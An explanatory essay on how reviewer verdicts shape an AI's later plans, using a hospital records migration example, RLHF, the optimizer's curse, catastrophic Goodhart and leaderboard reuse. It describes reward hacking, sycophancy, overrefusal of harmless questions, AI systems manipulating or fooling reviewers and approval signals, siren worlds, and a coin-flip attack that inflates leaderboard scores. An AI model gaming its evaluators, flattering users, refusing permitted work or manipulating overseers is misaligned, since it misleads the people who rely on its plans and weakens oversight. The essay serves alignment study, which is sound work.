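# How reviewing an AI's plan changes the plan

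## What a review loop is and how a verdict reaches the next plan

A review loop is any arrangement in which judgments on an AI system's plans affect the plans it proposes next. People usually set one up as a precaution, because a plan may be wrong and a person or a second AI can catch the mistake before anyone acts on it. But only plans that satisfy the reviewer go forward, so over many rounds the AI's plans can come to fit the reviewer's preferences and blind spots as well as the task.

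Suppose a hospital has to move its patient records to a new computer system. An AI drafts a plan that covers which departments move first, how long the old system stays off, and how staff will check the copied records. The reviewer, a manager in the hospital's IT department, has one hour. The first draft has no way to return to the old system if the new one fails on the first night, so the reviewer asks for one. The second draft adds it, but also spends nine pages on how each field in the old database maps onto the new one. With twenty minutes left, the reviewer asks for something shorter. The third draft covers the mapping in two lines, and the reviewer approves it. Nobody lied, and both requests were reasonable, but the shorter draft dropped a remark that doctors had recorded some drug allergies only in free-text notes, which the transfer leaves behind. The reviewer did not know about those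 notes and had skimmed past the remark in the second draft.

The AI in this story is the proposer. The plan is what will happen to the records if the hospital goes ahead, and the presentation is what the reviewer sees of it, including the wording, order, length and summary. The verdict is whatever the reviewer sends back, whether a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a written comment. The loop closes when the AI makes its next proposal. The plan and the presentation have separate names because either can change without the other. Between the second and third drafts, only the description of the transfer changed, and that was enough to win approval.

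### Four routes from a verdict to a later plan

The simplest way to use a reviewer's verdicts is to choose among several plans. The AI writes twenty migration plans instead of one, the reviewer (or a program that stands in for the reviewer) scores them, and the hospital carries out the one with the highest score. This changes which plan is carried out but doesn't change the AI. A plan can win because it is good or because this reviewer doesn't notice its faults.

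A language model writes each draft as a continuation of all the preceding text in the conversation, so a comment such as "make it shorter" influences the next version. The effect ends with the conversation unless somebody carries the comments over into another one. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A reviewer who reads it can react to the reasoning as well as the plan, so verdicts can shape both.

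Training goes further because it changes the model itself. A model chooses what to write according to its policy, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities. The best-known way to adjust the weights using people's verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its answers score higher with the reward model, which replaces human raters because people could never rate every answer themselves.

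If the hospital manager's verdicts went into such a training set, they would affect plans for hospitals whose staff had never met the manager. They would also pass on the manager's habits. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user said they felt like a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. Preference data that gives too much weight to support and confidence, and too little to accuracy, can reinforce such behaviour.

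Verdicts can also affect later plans through the people who build the system. Developers test a model, read the results and then change the training data, the standing instructions or the choice of which saved version to release. The next model can therefore be different even if no verdict enters the training data. In 2023 several chat models refused harmless questions because of a single alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a process on a Linux computer. Developers changed their training data and built tests for excessive refusal, and by Lambert's account the behaviour has since become less prominent.

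A bad habit can spread by the same route. Long answers scored well with the AI judges behind some automatic chat leaderboards, and the bias became so common that two of the leaderboards, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added a correction for length. The developers of the Olmo 3 model still used test results to choose between saved versions, but they preferred one with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning to the versions that AI judges of chat rated highest.

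In practice, the routes overlap. The manager's request for a shorter plan shapes the third draft within the conversation. The software company may later train its model on approved drafts, and a product team that notices short plans get approved sooner may instruct the AI to write short ones.

### Wanted and unwanted influence

When the manager asked for a way back, the fault was real and the next draft mended it. That is the influence a review is for. The request for a shorter draft had a mixed effect: it made the plan readable in the time available, and it removed the one remark that could have exposed the missing allergies. Influence is unwanted where the plan adapts to reviewer error, the gap between how good a plan looks to the reviewer and how good it is. In symbols, if q(p) is the real quality of a plan p and e(p) is the reviewer's error about it, the reviewer sees

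s(p) = q(p) + e(p).

A process can raise s by raising q, e, or both, and the verdict alone does not show how much each contributed.

Goodhart's law is the general form of the problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control; the popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. In overoptimization, the model's scores really do improve, even on new examples, but they stop tracking the real goal. A second IT manager with the same training and the same hour would therefore be of little help to the hospital, because the draft would probably please that manager just as much.

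Reward hacking is the corresponding term in machine learning for getting a high score in a way the designer would not have wanted. A statistical review that shares Lambert's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), defines it for RLHF as high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility. Its symptoms include repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not like. The review compares the process to adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst uses each result from a data set to choose what to try next on the same data, and can end up with findings that do not hold for other data. RLHF likewise estimates a target from data and then optimizes against the estimate. This moves the policy toward answers unlike those the data covered, and it can happen without any intention to deceive.

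*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed avoiding reward hacking as one of five practical research problems, and grouped it with those that stem from a wrong objective. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward hacking as a former theoretical curiosity that has become a systemic risk in large models.

A working test of how far a plan has adapted to its reviewer is whether it would differ if the reviewer had different blind spots but the facts stayed the same. Suppose the hospital had given the hour to a pharmacist who knows all about free-text allergy notes and nothing about server failures. The records, software and dangers would be the same, so if the pharmacist would have ended up with a different plan, the plan depends on who reads it. The less the plan would differ, the more the reviewer is outside the process that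 shapes it.

Hardly any reviewer who asks for changes is wholly outside in this sense. The pharmacist would have missed that the plan had no way back, and that fault would have stayed in. Limited reviewers ordinarily miss some faults that were already in the first draft. It is worse when a plan's faults become concentrated where the reviewer does not look, because the reviewer has sent back every draft with faults elsewhere.

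Researchers can't change a person's blind spots at will, but they can do something similar with reward models. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and used the second only to check it. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first reward model's scores stopped carrying over to the second's. The language model had begun to fit something peculiar to the reward model it was trained against. This comparison would miss an error common to both halves of the data, because the error would raise both scores together.

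### Tool AI and approval-directed agents

The hope that a powerful AI would be safe if it only made proposals is older than today's language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool writes a readable summary of the action, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that would also score well.

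Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Nothing in the display step instructs the software to maximize anything, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a deceptive display. Google Maps does well on the working test because it shows the same route to a driver who never notices toll roads as to one who never notices speed limits.

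Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that much of the difficulty is in the display step. An AI that plans better than people do cannot simply show its reasons. The chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move based on a search tree of billions of move sequences, which no player could read. The program therefore needs a criterion for choosing among possible explanations. If the criterion is a good outcome, it may choose a false explanation that steers the reader toward that outcome. If the criterion is the accuracy of the reader's beliefs, it may choose a forecast that comes true only because the reader believed it. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in defining precisely what a human adds by approving an AI's suggestion.

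Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) attributes nearly the whole problem to the AI's summary of its plan. An efficient plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory or typing a certain sequence of commands, which reviewers could not judge without the AI's account of where they lead. Armstrong also described an early version of how a verdict reaches the next plan through developers. Operators read a list of plans, find many of them horrifying, and rewire the AI to capture their meaning better. After a few rounds, they may see an acceptable plan near the top. This depends on the operators understanding the options. If they don't, each round removes only the plans they can recognize as horrifying.

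Commenters on *Tools versus agents* pointed out that the dispute depends on what P measures. If P measures only how well a plan would work once carried out, the reader's reaction doesn't affect the ranking. But if P also covers how operators respond to seeing the plan, then showing it to them is already an action with consequences, and a seductive description can raise the score. Including their response also has a benefit, because plans that operators would refuse score badly and drop off the list. Karnofsky's argument holds for a route planner but not for a language model trained with RLHF, which deliberately makes people's reactions part of the score.

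Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) instead made the reviewer's judgment the whole criterion. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom actually rates anything. Because Arthur only predicts the ratings, the imagined Hugh can have hours for each decision, along with powerful computers and many assistants, whereas the hospital's reviewer had one hour for three drafts. Christiano accepted that this would limit the quality of Arthur's actions. Arthur does only what looks good to both of them, so it would not play a brilliant chess move that Hugh cannot appreciate. In return, Christiano expected errors to be mild. If Hugh were lazy, Arthur would make a half-hearted effort, and somebody would soon notice unless Hugh approved of actions that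 concealed the mistake.

How Hugh rates actions affects which risks Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives across. Christiano suggested that Hugh could mark down any crossing that was risky given what Arthur knew, or could give a very bad rating to crossing a bridge that would collapse and only a small penalty to needless caution. A bare approval of the hospital's plan has the same defect as the 0-or-1 rating, because it doesn't indicate how bad a failure would be.

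Hugh's own mistakes are harder to deal with. Christiano conceded in *In defense of maximization* that the top-rated action may be one optimized to be misunderstood. He hoped that an agent would never look for such actions if its every internal step needed Hugh's approval. He was warier of developers searching for agents by their outward behaviour, because an agent that earns approval in test cases may not earn it elsewhere. In 2014 he thought advanced AI was unlikely to come from such a search. RLHF is fairly close to one, because developers adjust a model based on the scores of its outputs, with limited insight into how it produces them.

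The idea still has defenders, such as Steven Byrnes (2026) in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. He rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the family of algorithms Christiano hoped would build these agents, but keeps the underlying intuition and supports it with a distinction from the researcher Abram Demski. An AI that maximizes a human's later evaluation has a reason to manipulate that human, but an AI that scores its plans by the human's present judgment does not, because a person who hasn't yet been manipulated would give the plan "manipulate me" a low score. Some training methods similarly try to separate a verdict from its effects.

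Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. First, the AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations of plans in a form no human can read, so a learned imitation would have to replace the human, and nobody knows what happens when the two disagree. Second, the human's judgment would be worth little unless the plans stayed within what the human understands. Scoring plans by the reviewer's present judgment therefore guards against manipulation but does not remove the reviewer's blind spots, so the hospital manager still approves the two-line summary.

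## Searching for the plan a reviewer rates highest

Choosing the plan a reviewer rates highest can fit the plan to that reviewer, even if nobody trains the AI and the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. Suppose the hospital's AI writes a hundred migration plans, knowing nothing about who will read them, and the IT manager scores them all. The top plan usually scores well partly because it is good and partly because the manager missed some of its flaws, so it is likely to be better than average and also more overrated than average.

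### How much of the winning score is error

The size of the effect follows from s = q + e, where s is a plan's score, q is its real quality, and e is the reviewer's error. Suppose quality averages 0 across plans, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of a. The manager's errors also average 0, with a standard deviation of b. Assume that both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the error on a plan is independent of the plan's quality.

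The scores then also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(a² + b²), because the squares of the standard deviations add. Let M(n) be the average value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M(n) has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values of 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. The highest-scoring of n plans has an average score of M(n) × √(a² + b²).

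If a = b = 1, quality and error have the same distribution, and swapping them would not change any score. So on average each makes up half of any given score, including the highest. With a hundred plans, the highest score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5, and half of that is error.

If the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 3, the same argument works with one more step. An error of that size behaves exactly like the sum of nine independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, because nine ones add up to 3². The score is now a sum of ten interchangeable parts, and only one of them is quality, so quality supplies a tenth of it. The winner scores 2.51 × √10, or about 7.9, of which only 0.8 is real. For any a and b, the averages are

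quality of the winner = M(n) × a² / √(a² + b²)

error in the winner's score = M(n) × b² / √(a² + b²).

The table below gives the results for a = 1.

| Plans compared | Winner's quality, reviewer makes no errors | Winner's score, b = 1 | Winner's quality, b = 1 | Winner's score, b = 3 | Winner's quality, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
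| 200 | 2.75 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 8.68 | 0.87 |

Searching helps in this model, since the winner is always better than an average plan and gets better as n grows. But a more accurate reviewer helps much more than a longer list. The more accurate manager picks a better plan from ten than the less accurate one picks from two hundred. You can't tell this from the winning scores, because the less accurate manager's winner scores far higher. A hospital that trusted that score of 7.9 might shut down the old system early, relying on a plan that is barely better than average.

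### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this gap between estimated and actual value the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

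The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then chosen more often. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction in which the disappointment is larger and shrinks more slowly as the options' values move apart.

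The curse does not depend on bell curves. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a proof of two steps. Let w be the plan with the highest score and g the plan with the greatest real quality. Then

s(w) − q(w) ≥ s(w) − q(g) ≥ s(g) − q(g).

The first step holds because g is at least as good as w, and the second because w scores at least as high as g. The scores don't affect which plan is g, so if the reviewer is unbiased about every plan, the last expression averages 0. The first expression, the amount by which the winner is overrated, therefore averages 0 or more. The proof assumes nothing else about the errors, which may depend on one another.

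Such relations affect the size of the curse. Smith and Winkler considered two equally good options, each equally likely to look better or worse than it is by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks one that does. If the errors always go the same way, both options look too good half the time and too bad half the time, so the average disappointment is zero.

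The same applies to the hospital manager's ignorance about the free-text allergy notes. If all hundred plans leave those notes behind, the manager's ignorance raises every score equally and doesn't affect which plan wins, although every plan is dangerous. If half the plans include a slow manual step to copy the notes, the manager sees only a delay and scores those plans lower, so the search favours plans that lose the notes.

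Smith and Winkler propose treating a score as evidence and combining it with what the reviewer expected beforehand. In the bell-curve model, this means multiplying each score by a² / (a² + b²), which turns the 3.5 into 1.8 and the 7.9 into 0.8. This removes the disappointment, but if the errors are equally spread on all plans, the ranking stays the same. The correction changes the choice only when the reviewer knows that some plans are harder to judge. Suppose a conventional plan scores 2 with an error spread of 1, and an unusual plan scores 5 with an error spread of 3. After correction they are worth 1 and 0.5, so the reviewer chooses the conventional plan.

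Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such a correction are supposed to come from. In the hospital example, a manager who has never heard of the allergy notes has no reason to apply a larger discount to the plans that omit them.

### When further search stops helping

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare, so a very high score normally needs some quality too. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the most likely way for a plan to score 10 is with 5 from each. Getting 10 from one and 0 from the other is much less likely, because each further step from the middle of a bell curve cuts the probability by a larger factor.

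An error distribution can fall off more slowly than a bell curve. Suppose the chance of a large error falls only with the fourth power of its size, so that an error of 20 is a sixteenth as likely as an error of 10. A slightly larger error is then almost as likely as a large one, while each added unit of quality still makes a plan rarer by a growing factor. A plan that scores 10 most likely has about 0.4 of quality and 9.6 of error. At a score of 100, the most likely quality is about 0.04. A human reviewer with this error distribution would seldom make huge mistakes, but would make them far more often than a bell curve predicts, for instance by trusting a test report that wrongly marks the whole plan as sound.

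Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They considered a chooser who picks at random among all options that score above a threshold, and asked what happens as the threshold rises. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of its exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the picks falls back to the average of all the options. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, because the selection achieves nothing. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the picks grows without limit.

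The paper's main theorems extend the first result to RLHF, in which developers often penalize a model for drifting from its original behaviour. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn a high average reward without being any more useful, by keeping almost exactly to its original behaviour and very occasionally giving an enormously overrated answer.

Experiments can partly settle which case applies. Kwa and colleagues used two publicly available reward models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 answers from a chat model. Most sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one was ambiguous, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only small gains. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but only for these two fairly small reward models and the strings the search could reach.

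Light-tailed errors are not enough if they depend on a plan's quality, as a counterexample in the paper shows. Quality again has a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer judges very good and very bad plans perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on plans whose quality lies between −1 and 1. These errors average 0 at every level of quality. But a plan whose quality is 10 is far rarer than a middling plan that the reviewer overrates by 9, so the top scores go to middling plans. However high the hospital sets the threshold, the quality of its picks never gets much above 1. The paper suggests that a dependence between error and quality may also explain why other researchers have seen real quality fall when they optimized hard against a reward model.

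### Searches that take in the reviewer

In all these models the search only stumbles on the manager's errors. A capable AI could also predict how the manager will react to each plan, and then the reaction becomes one more thing for the search to adjust. Yudkowsky's name for this is user maximization. Arbital's *User maximization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, gives the example of an AI that chooses its policy to maximize the probability that the user's instructions are carried out. The wording sounds obedient, but it has two readings. If the instructions I are fixed, the AI maximizes

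P(I is carried out, given policy p).

If the user may still change the instructions, they depend on what the AI does, and it maximizes

P(I(p) is carried out, given policy p).

The AI can raise the second probability by getting the user to ask for something easier. At the hospital, the manager's request for a way back to the old system made the plan harder to complete. An AI that maximizes the chance of completing whatever the manager finally asks for would score better with a first draft that doesn't make the manager think about failure on the first night. It could choose that draft without disliking the manager or having a separate goal of manipulation, because its objective already depends on what the manager asks for. This argument applies only if the AI's search includes ways of influencing the manager and its predictions are good enough to tell which of them work. An AI that writes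 a hundred plans without any model of their reader doesn't meet those conditions.

Stuart Armstrong carried the idea to its extreme with a thought experiment about siren worlds. He imagined an evil superintelligent AI that could only design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors, along with a way to bring each one about. The AI must carry out every step honestly, so it can choose only which worlds to show. It would show a siren world, which looks irresistible under inspection but contains vast suffering in details the inspectors cannot reach. The AI would probably succeed, because any list of checks is much simpler than an entire future.

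Armstrong then removed the evil AI from the argument. A siren world is a possible future whether or not anyone designs it, so a search through all possible futures for the one that inspectors like best can still find it. The winner can also be bad without hiding anything horrible. Armstrong called futures in which everything serves to impress the inspector "marketing worlds". People in such a world might go around announcing their happiness in case somebody was watching, which people in a really good world would not do. It may well be easier to make people happy than to fake their happiness, in which case good futures would outnumber siren worlds. A bad future could still win, because the search picks the future that looks best, and a future that puts everything into looking good has an advantage over one that puts everything into being good.

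Extra checks have the same weakness. If the inspectors add an automatic test and a summary, the search finds a future that passes the test and has an attractive summary. Armstrong's solution was to search less. Inspectors could choose at random among the futures they find acceptable, or take the first acceptable one. They could also limit the search to 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already think important. This leaves about 33 million futures, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them unless one of the decisions switches on an AI that itself maximizes the inspectors' approval.

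Kwa and colleagues later analysed the procedure of picking at random among acceptable options, and their result shows a limit of Armstrong's solution. When errors are heavy-tailed, the procedure fails if the inspectors set a very high standard for what counts as acceptable. A modest standard avoids this but also lets in modest plans. Armstrong recognized a similar tension in choosing how many futures to search. A thousand random futures would almost certainly include no siren, but also nothing worth having.

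### Helping the reviewer

Christiano preferred to strengthen the reviewer. In *In defense of maximization* he considered a system that takes most of its actions without review, but chooses each one to get the most approval if the overseer were to review it. He included a case in which merely looking at a proposed action infects the overseer's computer and takes over the approval signal, but he thought several features would limit such dangers.

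The overseer approves single actions rather than whole futures, which leaves much less room for a siren, a future that looks good to the reviewer but is bad. AI helpers about as capable as the proposer could point out misunderstandings and find the strongest objections to an action. Slightly weaker AI systems could look for flaws in the approval process beforehand, which matters most for flaws that would do irreversible damage the first time. Christiano admitted that his other safeguard, approval of the system's internal steps, could not cover every step and had to stop at some level, perhaps at routines weaker than the overseer.

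In the best-of-n model, helpers could improve the chosen plan by reducing rating errors. If nine reviewers each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, the errors in their average score have a standard deviation of 1. Among a hundred plans, this raises the quality of the top-rated plan from 0.8 to 1.8. But if none of the nine has heard of the allergy notes, they all make the same mistake, and averaging doesn't remove it. Christiano's defence therefore depends on helpers who report what they find and whose blind spots differ from the overseer's. He could not think of a credible concrete case in which maximizing approval would be especially harmful, but said he would be more comfortable with a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

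### Turner's case against maximizing evaluations

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that adding reviewers cannot fix an AI whose only aim is to get high ratings for its plans. Such an AI values a plan that gets a high rating by fooling the reviewer as much as one that deserves the rating, so it looks for ways to fool the reviewer, and the designers have to hope that none of them work. Turner estimated about a 95% chance that developers will fail to train an evaluator that is secure against an equally capable AI, and about a 90% chance even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the AI.

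His illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care either about working hard or about plans that she would judge to be hard work. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. Then the second notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher if they keep him near the teacher, so he studies a little less and spends more time in the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might find an argument, or even a string of scribbles, that would make her give the highest possible rating, and he would have no reason left to study. The first version could discover the same weaknesses in her judgment but would have no use for them.

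Turner's alternative is an AI that values an outcome itself instead of a high rating for its plan. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he describes values as influences on decisions that affect which plans an agent thinks of in the first place. An AI that values diamonds might begin with an empty plan and keep any change that it expects to produce more diamonds. It would also choose which lines of thought to pursue, and would avoid any that it expected to trick it into a worthless plan, because being tricked leads to fewer diamonds. It might still make mistakes, but it would not search for plans that trick it.

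On this view, values do not have to be perfect. A person who likes candy has thousands of small habits connected with it, and would still like candy after losing the habit of salivating at the word. But an evaluator that an AI tries to maximize has to be right about every plan the AI can think of, since a single hugely overrated plan can get the highest rating. Turner makes the same complaint about the correction for the optimizer's curse, because a wide enough search will find any place where the expectations behind it are badly wrong.

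Turner's argument applies only to an AI that is motivated by the evaluation of its plans. Somebody who thinks of five plans for an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun uses an evaluation without being motivated by high evaluations. Developers may use an evaluator to train an AI, but what the AI ends up caring about is a separate question. Turner's conclusion also requires that the AI consider a wide range of plans and that the evaluator misjudge some of them. He thought developers should abandon Christiano's approval-directed agents too, at least if an action can be as complex as three paragraphs of English. The alternative requires that developers be able to give an AI the intended value and that the AI be good at predicting which thoughts would mislead it.

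### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that an AI searching a huge range of plans for the highest evaluation would exploit the evaluator's errors, but he denied that this was a reason to prefer Turner's alternative. In nearly every proposal he knew of, people supply information about what is good, and that information influences which plans the AI selects. Mistakes can occur when people use that information to instill a value, just as they can when people use it to build an evaluation. For example, the mother might raise a boy who values challenging work and signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

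Shah also doubted that generating only two or three plans is safer in itself, since something has to determine which two or three. In the best-of-n model, choosing among three plans adds only 0.6 of error to the winner's score when quality and error have equal spreads, but this assumes the plans are random. An AI trained on thousands of the manager's past approvals does not draw its plans at random. Most of the selection happened during training, and all three plans may have the same well-hidden fault.

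Turner replied that removing one small part of a value does little harm. Shah agreed, but said the real risk is instilling the wrong value altogether. Suppose developers reward an AI for making diamonds and once, by mistake, reward it for producing pictures of diamonds. It may come to value the pictures and pursue them with all its ability. Or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and fill the universe with clear quartz. Another commenter objected that the AI itself decides what counts as being tricked. A plan that its designers would see as exploiting a flaw in its values might look to the AI like a clever idea.

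The main disagreement emerged in a further exchange. One participant argued that developers must give an AI that maximizes evaluations the intended motivation and also an evaluator that can withstand every plan the AI devises, whereas an AI with direct values needs only the intended motivation. Shah answered that both requirements come from the same underlying problem, that people find it hard to judge an AI's plans accurately. Developers who cannot tell diamonds from pictures of diamonds will reward the wrong behaviour in training and instil the wrong value. If they can judge the plans accurately, they already have most of a sound evaluator.

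Shah called this argument loose because the two designs may need different degrees of accuracy. Getting 80% of the way to accurate judgment might be enough to instil a good value, while an evaluator under constant attack might need more than 99%. If so, Turner's design has an advantage. Shah and the other participant eventually agreed that neither design was obviously more promising, though the other participant still leaned toward direct values. Forced to choose, Shah leaned the other way, because people often do not know what they want an AI to value and would rather have it follow a process they trust, such as doing scientific research and nothing else.

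## What each approval or rejection tells the proposer

When the AI revises a plan, it writes each draft after reading the hospital manager's verdicts on the earlier ones, so the tenth draft can reflect whatever the AI learned about the manager from the first nine verdicts. This can't happen when the manager scores a hundred finished plans, because the plans were written before the scoring. Statisticians study the same situation in adaptive data analysis, but with something simpler in place of the manager, a fixed set of test cases that people consult repeatedly while they improve a program. The formal work began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

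### Why a reused test becomes less reliable

Suppose a test consists of n cases with known answers, picked at random from all the cases that matter. A program's score is the share of these n cases that it gets right. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right among all cases. If the developer finishes the program before anyone runs the test, the score works like an opinion poll. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the score being off by more than ε is at most

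2 exp(−2nε²).

If the developer finishes k programs beforehand, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large. The margin of error grows slowly with k because the exponential shrinks so fast. With 4,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.02 for one program and 0.03 for a hundred.

The calculation requires the programs to be independent of the particular cases in the test. They no longer are once a developer uses a score to decide what to build next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that each step of an analysis may be sound for any fixed earlier results, but the analyst uses earlier results that came from the same data. The next program then depends partly on which cases happened to be in the test, even if the developer never sees a case or an answer.

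*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far this can go with a competitor who knows nothing about the problem. In a machine learning competition like those hosted by the company Kaggle, teams submit lists of predicted answers, here all 0 or 1, and a public leaderboard shows how well each list matches some of the hidden answers. The competitor submits k lists of coin flips, keeps those that get at least half the answers right, and combines them by taking the majority answer for each case.

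With 4,000 scored answers, a list of coin flips gets 50% right on average and usually lands within a percentage point of that. The lists that the competitor keeps average about 50.6%. The extra 0.6 points are luck, but on the same answers that determine the score. As the number of lists, k, increases, the surplus of correct votes on a typical case grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter in the votes grows only with √k. The combined list therefore beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of scored answers. With a thousand submissions, the score is about 61%.

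Blum and Hardt ran the procedure on 12,000 random answers. The leaderboard used 4,000 of them, and the competitor did not know which. The public score kept rising with the number of submissions, but on the other 8,000 answers the combined list stayed at about 50%, because the verdicts contained no information about them. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, used a smaller test of 1,000 answers and also reversed the lists that scored below half instead of discarding them. The score reached 80% within a thousand submissions.

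This competitor set out to inflate the score, but a developer who tries many small changes and combines the ones that raise the score follows much the same procedure in good faith.

### Counting the bits

The damage that reuse can do depends on how many different series of verdicts the developer could have received. If the verdicts are the developer's only source of information about the test, each possible series leads to one final program. M possible series therefore lead to at most M final programs, and one could in principle list them all before running the test. Dwork and colleagues use this to extend the ordinary guarantee. If each program on the list has at most a β chance of getting a misleading score, the final program has at most an M × β chance.

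Hoeffding's inequality supplies β. Setting M × 2 exp(−2nε²) equal to the acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n ),

which is the form used by Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Each yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit and so at most doubles M. An exact score on 4,000 cases can take 4,001 values, which is about 12 bits. The table gives the error bound for the next program the developer submits, with n = 4,000 and δ = 0.05.

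| Verdicts received so far | Bits revealed, at most | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.02 |
| 100 yes-or-no verdicts, at most five of them yes | 26 | 0.05 |
| 100 yes-or-no verdicts | 100 | 0.10 |
| 100 exact scores | 1,200 | 0.32 |

A developer who wanted the original 0.02 after 100 yes-or-no verdicts would need a test of about 79,000 cases.

All these figures are worst-case bounds. They cover a developer who uses every bit to fit chance features of these particular cases, and actual errors can be far smaller. Even the coin-flip competitor, which needs only a yes or no on each list, gains about 0.036 after 100 lists, a little over a third of the bound. A developer who uses the same verdicts to learn which kinds of program work might lose almost nothing.

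The bound is lower in the row with at most five approvals because the proposer learns little from one more rejection when nearly every verdict is a rejection. Dwork and colleagues built a reusable test on a similar idea. The analyst first measures a program on training data, and a separate algorithm compares the result with the hidden cases. If the two agree, the analyst learns only that; otherwise, the analyst gets a figure with random noise added. The number of questions such a test can answer grows exponentially with the number of cases, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

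### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, limits what a leaderboard reveals. The organizers choose a step size η, such as 0.01, and treat each submission as follows:

1. They compute its error rate on the hidden cases.
2. If this is lower than the team's best published error rate by more than η, they publish the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise they publish the old rate again.

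A submission slightly better than the record therefore gets the same response as one that is much worse. Most of the coin-flip lists get no new score, so the competitor has little to combine. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to keep only the lists that had set a record, but the Ladder's score still rose only slightly. Zheng later defeated the version they used, which sets the step size automatically, by swapping two answers at a time, but the attacks he tried failed against a fixed step size.

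The error bound again follows from counting bits. An error rate can fall by η at most about 1/η times, so the few submissions that set records, together with their scores, fully describe a history of k responses. That description takes roughly (1/η) × log k bits, which can produce an error of about √(log k / ηn). Rounding adds an error of about η. A larger step η reveals less but makes the scores coarser. The two errors balance when η is about (log k / n)^(1/3), and the total error is then of the same order. Going from ten submissions to ten thousand multiplies this bound by about 1.6. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase makes the coin-flip attack about 32 times as effective, unless the score approaches its maximum first.

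Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than an error of about √(log k / n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives a randomized version that comes closer to this limit, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

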